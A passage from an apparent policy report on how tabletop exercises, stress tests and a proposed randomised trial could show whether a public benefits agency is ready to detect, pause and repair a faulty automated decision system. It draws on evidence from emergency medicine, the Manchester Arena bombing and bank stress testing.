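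The harm caused by the unfinished work is difficult to estimate. The Inquiry believes the UK would have been far better prepared if it had properly implemented the lessons of past exercises. But Cygnus dealt only with influenza and gave participants no chance to practise stopping the virus from spreading early on, so even a government that had completed all 22 lessons could have lacked a system for mass testing. The count also gives every lesson the same weight. Officials had finished a draft emergency bill while plans for extra capacity in health and social care remained incomplete. The benefits agency could similarly close nine of its ten gaps and still have no way to reach families who don't appeal. It would do better to report how many households each open gap puts at risk.

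### Who should see the findings

Few outsiders could press the government about Cygnus because few had seen the report. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained it only after another organisation went to court in 2020. It learned in 2022 of a second 2016 exercise, on dangerous infectious diseases. Its chief executive told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that councils would have changed their plans if they had known quarantine might matter. The Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include publishing a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six months, unless national security prevents it.

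Publishing the findings would create problems for the benefits agency. The reviewer who admitted that her team leader had told her to stick to her own cases might not say so again if she expected it to appear in a newspaper. FEMA advises evaluators not to attribute remarks to individuals, but leaving out her name would hardly protect her in a team of four. Some findings would also help people cheat. If the agency announced that the model treats an unanswered letter as evidence that a household has left, households that had left would know to reply.

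Bank regulators have had a similar argument about whether to publish stress-test results. Ponte Marques, Pancaro and colleagues (2022) studied the European tests in *Does the disclosure of stress test results affect market behaviour?* and found that publication gave investors new information and helped them tell banks apart. Goldstein and Sapra reviewed the theoretical literature in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* and favoured disclosure because it promotes financial stability, while accepting that it can make individual banks less efficient. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, banks that expect publication may be less frank with regulators or tidy up their balance sheets to pass.

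In the model used in *The dark side of stress tests*, however, disclosure lowers the expected risk-adjusted profits of a sizeable share of banks, and the effect is stronger for banks whose failure would endanger the system. Data from the 2011 and 2014 tests support the model's results.

Not all of this applies to a public agency. Publication disciplines banks largely because investors can sell their shares, but a claimant who reads that her benefits agency failed a test can't move to another one. Publication would have to work through auditors, journalists, charities and legislators, who may not take an interest. The main harm in the banking model doesn't apply either, because the agency has no profits to lose and no investors to frighten. The worry about frankness does apply, and may be greater at an agency, because a tabletop exercise depends on people admitting what they don't know, while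 a bank test relies mostly on financial data.

The agency can avoid most of these costs by publishing its gaps, repairs, owners and deadlines while keeping the discussion confidential. If publishing the details of a gap would help someone cheat, the agency can withhold them until it has made the repair or a fixed date has passed, whichever comes first. Without that date, the agency could use a slow repair to justify withholding the details for longer.

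The full report can also go in confidence to an auditor or a legislative committee, but this works only if the recipient has the time to follow it up and the power to demand answers. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants governments to report to their legislatures on emergency preparedness at least every three years, including which recommendations they have accepted or rejected, when they will carry them out and what progress they have made. A benefits agency could use the same format every year. If it decides not to fix a gap, a named official should explain why and describe the consequences of leaving it open. Welfare advisers would still see only the published version, so the agency should ask them separately whether its repairs are reaching claimants.

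### The charge that exercises are theatre

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that exercises are just for show. The system's owner chooses a failure that her safeguards can handle, nobody has defined what would count as failing, and the report describes the arrangements as broadly sound. Such an exercise is worse than none, because the agency can now show a minister the report as evidence that it is ready.

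Van Loo argues that agencies left to themselves often design tests in ways that obscure their own failures, which saves face and makes change less likely. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that British exercise reports had become "an end in themselves". Exercises held between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly revealed the same weaknesses in testing, isolation, border controls and surge capacity. Bank tests are harder to dismiss as theatre because the regulator can require a bank that fails one to take preventive steps, such as reducing its risky debt.

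One remedy is to have outsiders write or challenge the scenario, as the Inquiry recommends for pandemic exercises. They need access to contracts and procedures that the agency would rather keep private, and perhaps a week or two to understand the system. They may also propose a scenario that could never happen. Two agencies can save the fees by writing scenarios for each other, although each might write an easy one in the hope of getting one in return. The system's owner should not choose or pay whoever does the work.

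Setting the pass criteria beforehand costs almost no money, but a chief executive has to sign a standard that her agency may fail in front of its auditor. She will be tempted to set an easy one, so someone else should approve it. Staff may also prepare for whatever the criteria measure and neglect the rest. In the agency's exercise, one of the most useful discoveries was that a reviewer could restore a payment by hand in about 20 minutes, and no criterion would have covered that. The note-taker should therefore keep recording surprises, whatever the score.

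Unannounced retests are the most convincing remedy and the hardest on staff. To find out whether reviewers would report a pattern, the agency could plant 40 dummy appeals that rest only on an unanswered letter. At 84 minutes each, these would take 56 hours, or two days' work for the whole team, and 40 real households would wait longer for a decision. Ten dummy appeals would take only half a day, but the pattern would be easier to miss. The agency should tell staff that it runs such tests and won't use them to judge individuals, without saying when the next one will be. Drills on stopping the system take less work, since a test copy and an hour of two people's time may be enough.

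Even with these safeguards, a run of passes is hard to interpret. Van Loo notes that American banks have consistently passed their stress tests in recent years, which gave observers more confidence in the financial system during the downturn of 2020. The banks may have been sound, or the tests may have been too mild to expose their weaknesses. An agency can check whether its own test is too mild by making it harder after each pass. If the agency copes when 30 percent of flags are wrong, the organisers can run the scenario again with the chief executive on leave, then with nobody answering the vendor's emergency line, until the response fails.

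## Judging whether exercises improve readiness

No published study has measured how an institution handles an AI failure before and after an exercise. RAND Europe recorded what officials in its sessions said they would do, and CISA used its sessions to write a playbook, but nobody later checked whether the organisations had become quicker at stopping a faulty system. The case for exercises therefore rests on evidence from other fields. Emergency medicine has the most, because hospitals have long rehearsed disasters and a few have faced a real one soon afterwards.

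Reviewers in that field often use a scale from Donald Kirkpatrick, an American researcher on workplace training. It has four levels.

| Level | What it measures | A measure for the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants found the exercise worthwhile | A feedback form at the end of the morning |
| Learning | What participants know or can do that they couldn't before | Whether all nine can name the people who may pause the system |
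| Behaviour | What they do differently at work | Whether the complaints manager reports similar complaints as a suspected fault |
| Results | What changes for the people the institution serves | How long a wrongly suspended household waits for its money |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, everyone at the agency could learn that the chief executive can pause the system, but the operations manager might still be reluctant to call her on a Sunday.

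Kirkpatrick had training courses in mind, so the scale fits a stress test imperfectly. People should leave a course more confident, but they should feel less confident after a stress test that finds serious gaps. The organisers would have had reason to worry if the agency's managers had felt well prepared after their exercise.

### Most studies stop at reaction and learning

Participants usually like exercises. Dausey and Moore (2014), in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, describe 12 tabletop exercises on pandemic influenza that they ran in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, with 558 participants from 14 countries. Six of the exercises ended with a rating form. In five of them, 86 to 100 percent of participants rated the overall quality good or excellent, and in all six at least 82 percent planned to use what they had learned. Ratings were lowest on whether the exercise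 had found important gaps in preparedness. Only 50 to 77 percent of participants, depending on the exercise, agreed that it had.

That rating matters most for a stress test. Dausey and Moore suggest that discussion can't test operations directly, that time was short, that participants may disagree about what counts as a key gap, and that in some countries people may have been uncomfortable criticising their government. A benefits agency would share at least the last problem, since its reviewers may also be uncomfortable criticising their managers.

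Tabletop exercises can still find specific gaps. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* (Chugh, Akande et al., 2024) reports on World Health Organization exercises in four countries. In the Cook Islands, participants struggled to work out whether animal-health or human-health officials would lead the early response to a virus that had spread from cats. In Costa Rica, many participants did not know the national strategy for communicating health risks. Stress tests are meant to produce findings like these, but the evaluation relied on participants' opinions, and the paper lists only fixes that the countries proposed, not fixes they had made.

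There is more evidence on learning. A 2017 scoping review led by Skryabina covered 86 studies of health emergency exercises, about three-quarters of them American. It found that immediately after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent, and organisations had often found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies had checked whether the improvements lasted or helped in a real emergency, so both remained unclear. A related 2018 review of 64 studies looked only at how organisers evaluate exercises.

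Expensive exercises have not produced much better evidence. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) found 20 studies of full-scale exercises, some with hundreds of people playing casualties. Seven measured reactions, and fifteen measured learning, which included whether teams followed their protocols and how long tasks took. Only one measured behaviour and results, by examining the response to a school shooting in Colorado that happened six months after an exercise, including how quickly responders completed their tasks and how many of the injured died. All 20 studies were observational, and their measures differed so much that the reviewers could not combine the results.

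Cheaper simulations may teach people nearly as much as full-scale exercises. In *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) reviewed exercises that create time pressure without actors or real equipment, and found many of the same learning benefits as in full-scale ones. This is encouraging for agencies with little money, but even if two formats teach equally well, they might not prepare people equally well for a real failure.

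Few studies track what happens to the lessons from exercises. In *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022) reviewed 22 articles, nearly all about live exercises, and found no randomised trials. Thirteen of the articles (59 percent) reported actions that the organisers had taken or planned to take. That figure could overstate how often exercises lead to change, because it includes planned actions, which can go undone for a long time, as they did after Exercise Cygnus. It could also be too low, because a hospital may change its plan after the article is published. Ledbury and colleagues suspect that many organisers treat the exercise itself as the goal.

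The review by Chambers and colleagues is the most recent, but 10 of its 15 studies evaluated a single exercise. Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the effect of the exercise from that of a new manager, a real emergency or another year's experience. Mahdi and colleagues (2023) nevertheless concluded from their review of 29 papers that there was "no doubt" that simulation exercises were an excellent tool, while calling for more rigorous evaluation of them.

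### Two exercises before the Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people as a concert ended at the Manchester Arena. Another 116 needed hospital treatment. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held two exercises for this kind of attack, so researchers had a rare chance to study whether exercises help in a real emergency.

Exercise Elsa, on 22 March, was a tabletop exercise for 108 health staff, most of them commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. Exercise Socrates, a week later, was an operations-based exercise that simulated a bombing and shooting at Manchester Airport in real time. Ambulance staff distributed 187 simulated casualties among hospitals, which practised triage and planned the patients' care. Both exercises used a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take, so that ambulance controllers wouldn't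 have to phone each hospital to ask for beds.

Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff between August and December 2017 and received 86 responses, 79 of them from people who had responded to the Arena bombing. They also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders. In the survey, 36 people had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. (Three of the 36 had attended a different exercise, in London.)

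| Measure | Took part in an exercise | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| How well their own training had prepared them (mean rating) | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Effectiveness of their own response (mean rating) | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination (mean rating) | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Their main role was clear | 92% | 90% |
| They followed the major incident plan | 79% | 79% |
| They understood how the plan's limitations would be addressed | 89% | 62% |

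Participants felt better trained than the other group, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it was the only significant one among the study's 18 main comparisons. But the two groups rated their own and their organisations' performance on the night almost the same.

The exercises may still have improved performance. With groups this small, the survey had less than an even chance of detecting an improvement smaller than about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The exercises may also have helped people who didn't attend. One consultant said that colleagues who had missed them were glad to have him there because he knew what to do. If participants led everyone else through the night, comparing the two groups would understate the benefit.

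The interviews contain better evidence of an effect. One clinician said he had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for patients with head injuries, and he believed that doing so had saved lives. Others had fixed simple problems with blood supplies in the weeks between the exercise and the attack. The distribution plan was still in development in May, and one interviewee said that the health services would not have used it on the night of the attack without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. The plan governed where patients went whether or not the staff treating them had attended the exercise, so comparing the two groups of staff would not show its benefits.

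Skryabina and colleagues provide useful evidence that the exercises enhanced the response. They call it "strong objective evidence", but it isn't objective, because every measure came from staff describing their own work between eleven weeks and almost seven months later. Nobody compared treatment times or had independent observers judge decisions, and the claim that lives were saved rests on the opinions of the people who made those decisions.

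Self-selection is harder to rule out than the survey's background data suggest. The two groups had similar education and years of experience, but the survey didn't measure enthusiasm. One interviewee mentioned colleagues who had actively wanted to take part in the exercises and then came in to respond on the night. People like that might have felt well prepared even without the exercises. Staff also received the survey link through their organisations, and those who thought the exercises were worthwhile may have been more willing to answer. When the exercises took place, three of the researchers worked for the Public Health England department responsible for emergency response, although they did not help to deliver the exercises.

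Ledbury and colleagues read the study more cautiously. They accept that staff attributed their confidence to the recent exercise, but say that any difference in performance between those who attended and those who didn't "remains elusive". That seems right for individual staff. The adoption of the new plan is a plausible and important benefit for the health services as a whole, but the evidence for it is mainly the memories of people who were there.

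The result may apply less well elsewhere because the bombing came only 54 days after Socrates. Several interviewees said that the exercise was still fresh in their minds. One panicked for a few minutes, then found her action card and fell back on her training. She didn't know whether she would have done as well six months later. At an agency that runs one exercise a year, staff memories of the last exercise will usually be much older when a real failure happens.

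### The weakness that police had already found

The same attack also shows how little an exercise achieves if nobody acts on its findings. Greater Manchester Police relied on a Force Duty Officer, an inspector who took charge of the early response to a major incident. In May 2016 the force took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock terrorist attack on a shopping centre. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, the officer in that role was overwhelmed during the exercise, particularly in the early stages. A year later, 26 minutes after the real explosion, the officer on duty was struggling to perform all his roles, and colleagues found it difficult to reach him by telephone. He told the public inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed, but its chairman, John Saunders, concluded that he had too much to do.

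Ng (2021) reported in *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* that, six months before the attack, the police inspectorate had also warned Greater Manchester Police about its reliance on this one officer. The force later admitted that it had not acted on lessons from exercises that could have reduced the burden on him. The North West Ambulance Service made a similar admission about its own joint exercises.

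The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) found that many non-specialist responders knew little or nothing of the emergency plans, and that those who understood the plans did not always follow them. Only three paramedics entered the room where the bomb had exploded. Police, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising hoardings and crowd barriers.

These findings are compatible with the hospital study. Three-quarters of its respondents worked in acute hospitals, while the worst failures occurred at the scene, before patients reached hospital. The exercises differed in what people did next. Hospital staff used a plan they had just practised. The police exercise was also useful, since it identified the overloaded officer a year in advance, but the force didn't do enough to relieve him.

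An evaluation should therefore measure separately whether an exercise finds the right problems and whether the institution repairs them. Feedback forms from Winchester Accord could have been excellent without making the officer's job any easier. The number of exercises isn't a good measure of readiness either, since the force had held more than 100 relevant ones in the two years before the bombing. Some lessons from those exercises may have led to improvements that prevented other failures, but people investigating a disaster look for missed warnings and have less reason to count the ones that were acted on.

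### Cybersecurity and scenario planning

AI failures resemble cyber incidents more closely than bombings because AI failures and cyber incidents both involve technical evidence and outside suppliers. But research on cybersecurity tabletop exercises is limited. In *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), Vykopal and colleagues identified 140 papers and reviewed 14 in detail. They found that most of the research dealt with exercises that did not systematically collect data on what trainees had learned.

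Commercial surveys associate exercises with large benefits. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2022 found that breaches cost $2.66 million less, on average, at organisations that had an incident response team and tested their plan than at those that did neither. Organisations that test their plans probably also have better backups and more security staff, so testing may not account for the whole difference. IBM also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells incident response services.

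A trial of phishing training used a better method. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation to different kinds of training or to none, then sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. The trained employees' failure rate was only about two percentage points lower than that of the untrained employees. Clicking on a link is much simpler than suspending a benefits system, so the result doesn't predict what a tabletop exercise would achieve. But the trial does show that researchers can test workplace behaviour without warning and on a large scale, and that popular training can do very little.

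Scenario planning, in which managers imagine several futures and test their strategies against them, is also widely used with little proof that it works. Practitioners' accounts of their own projects outnumber controlled studies. In one controlled experiment, reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Meissner and Wulf found that the method made people less influenced by how a choice was worded. Rohrbeck and Kum, in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), assessed how well companies prepared for the future in 2008 and found that the best-prepared were 33 percent more profitable than average seven years later, but well-run companies may be better at both preparing and making a profit. Neither study tested whether imagining a failure would help a benefits agency restore payments.

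### What carries over to AI failures

The most transferable finding from Manchester is that practising a particular plan can give people the confidence to use it. A written instruction that lets the operations manager pause the system is as new and untried as the casualty plan was in May 2017. She is more likely to use it if she has already paused a test copy without serious harm.

The evidence is less helpful about how an institution notices a problem. Everyone near the Arena knew within seconds that something was badly wrong, but in the invented agency the fault builds up over weeks, and the reviewer who sees the pattern might not report it. Emergency exercises mostly begin after the alarm has been raised. For a slow failure, an exercise could help most by making people more likely to raise the alarm, and few of the medical studies measured anything comparable.

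Recent practice is also less likely to explain a successful response to a slow failure. Hospital staff need to remember their roles for one night, but an agency's response may take three months, during which people go on leave and change jobs. A written procedure that a newcomer can follow is therefore probably more useful to the agency than staff's memory of an exercise.

Managers may also face a supplier who denies there is a problem, which surgeons treating injured patients usually don't. A vendor can maintain for weeks that its model meets the accuracy target. An exercise can prepare managers for this by making them decide on incomplete evidence, but practice might also make them too quick to act. After a scenario in which the vendor was wrong, a manager may distrust the next vendor who is right. Any measure of readiness should therefore include how often the agency pauses a system that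 is working properly.

The most important difference is that the agency may have caused the harm. Neither the hospital staff nor their colleagues caused the bombing, and they had every reason to treat the injured as quickly as possible. At an agency, the person who must order the repair may have approved the system, and so may be reluctant to admit that it failed. Medical exercises provide almost no evidence on whether rehearsal makes people more willing to admit a mistake. It might, because they can practise on an invented failure without consequences, but it might equally teach them which questions to expect and how to deflect them.

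AI governance is in one respect easier to study than emergency response, because a benefits system makes mistakes every day. The invented agency wrongly suspends payments to about 400 households in an ordinary month, and its computers record when each payment stopped and restarted. Researchers can also send the agency a realistic complaint at any time, at almost no cost, to see how it responds. Bombings are rare and all different, which is why Pek and colleagues found only one study that followed responders into a real incident.

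### A trial that agencies could run

Researchers could recruit agencies that use AI in decisions about individuals and randomly assign them to hold an exercise in month 1 or month 5. In month 4, when only the early group has had its exercise and three months to make repairs, every agency would receive an unannounced simulated complaint. Every agency would eventually hold an exercise, which should make recruitment easier.

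Assigning whole agencies avoids the problem in Manchester, where staff who had missed the exercises worked alongside staff who had attended. It also tests the exercise and the repairs together, which is right because an exercise that leads to no changes isn't worth its cost.

For a benefits agency, the complaint might work as follows:

1. The researchers create 20 dummy households, and the system suspends their payments for the same bad reason.
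2. A welfare adviser who is in on the test complains on behalf of five of them. The other 15 never complain.
3. The clock for time to stop runs from the arrival of the complaints until someone with the authority to do so orders a pause.
4. A safety contact inside the agency intercepts the order before it affects real payments, and tells staff that this is a test.
5. Staff then carry out the repair as a drill. The clock for time to repair stops when all 20 dummy households have their money back.

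Without the 15 silent households, an agency that only answers complaints would get a perfect score. If nobody has ordered a pause after 30 working days, the safety contact reveals the test and the repair drill begins. Since staff know about the drill, repair times will probably be shorter than in a real failure, but this should affect both groups about equally.

The fault should differ from the one in the exercise, or the trial would measure how well people remember the exercise. At another time, chosen at random, each agency should receive five unrelated complaints about suspensions that were correct. An agency that orders a pause over those complaints has become more prone to false alarms rather than better prepared. The people scoring the responses should not know which group an agency belongs to. Staff should say afterwards whether they had suspected a test, since those who had recently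 been through an exercise might be more alert to one.

The chief executive has to consent on the agency's behalf. As with any unannounced retest, staff should know that one may happen, and researchers should report results by agency, never by individual.

The number of agencies required depends mainly on how much their response times vary. Such times usually have a long tail, with most agencies taking days and a few taking months, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. For each group, the number needed is roughly

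n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

Here, s is the standard deviation of the logged times and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

If an exercise halves the time to stop, d is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. If s is 1 and a typical agency takes nine days, about two-thirds of agencies take between three and 24 days. With these values of d and s, the trial would need 33 agencies in each group. If one in six drops out, it should recruit 40 per group, or 80 in all.

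Both assumptions are guesses, and the required sample size is sensitive to them. If exercises cut the time by only a quarter, the trial would need about 190 agencies per group before allowing for dropouts. If s is 1.4, because the agencies run very different systems, the trial would need about 64 per group even to detect a halving of the time. A pilot with about ten agencies would give a rough idea of the variation. Testing each agency once before the trial could also reduce the number required, although the agencies would learn something from that test.

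Some agencies will never order a pause, so their times will have no end point. The researchers could use statistical methods that handle incomplete times, or measure the share of agencies that stop the system within five working days. To detect a rise in that share from 30 to 60 percent, they would need about 40 agencies per group, before allowing for dropouts.

Recruiting eighty agencies is realistic if local governments take part. The GovAI Coalition alone has more than 850 member agencies, though many may not run a system that affects anyone's income or housing. The trial would allow a fair comparison between its two groups, but it would not show how an unwilling agency would respond, because the volunteers would probably be more interested in oversight than the agencies that refused.

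A second round of complaints in month 8 would help show whether the benefit fades. By then, the late group would be three months past its exercise and the early group seven months past. If the early group had slowed down, agencies would have a reason to practise more than once a year. Scoring every agency's written rules before the first complaint would also help answer the open question of whether good written rules predict good behaviour.

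The trial would measure behaviour, Kirkpatrick's third level, in cases involving fictional households. To measure results, the fourth level, researchers would have to follow real decisions for a year or two afterwards. They should measure how long wrongly suspended households wait for their money. This is fairer than counting the errors each agency records, because an agency that gets better at noticing mistakes will record more of them. The measure should include wrongly suspended households that the agency missed, found through an independent check of a random sample of suspensions.
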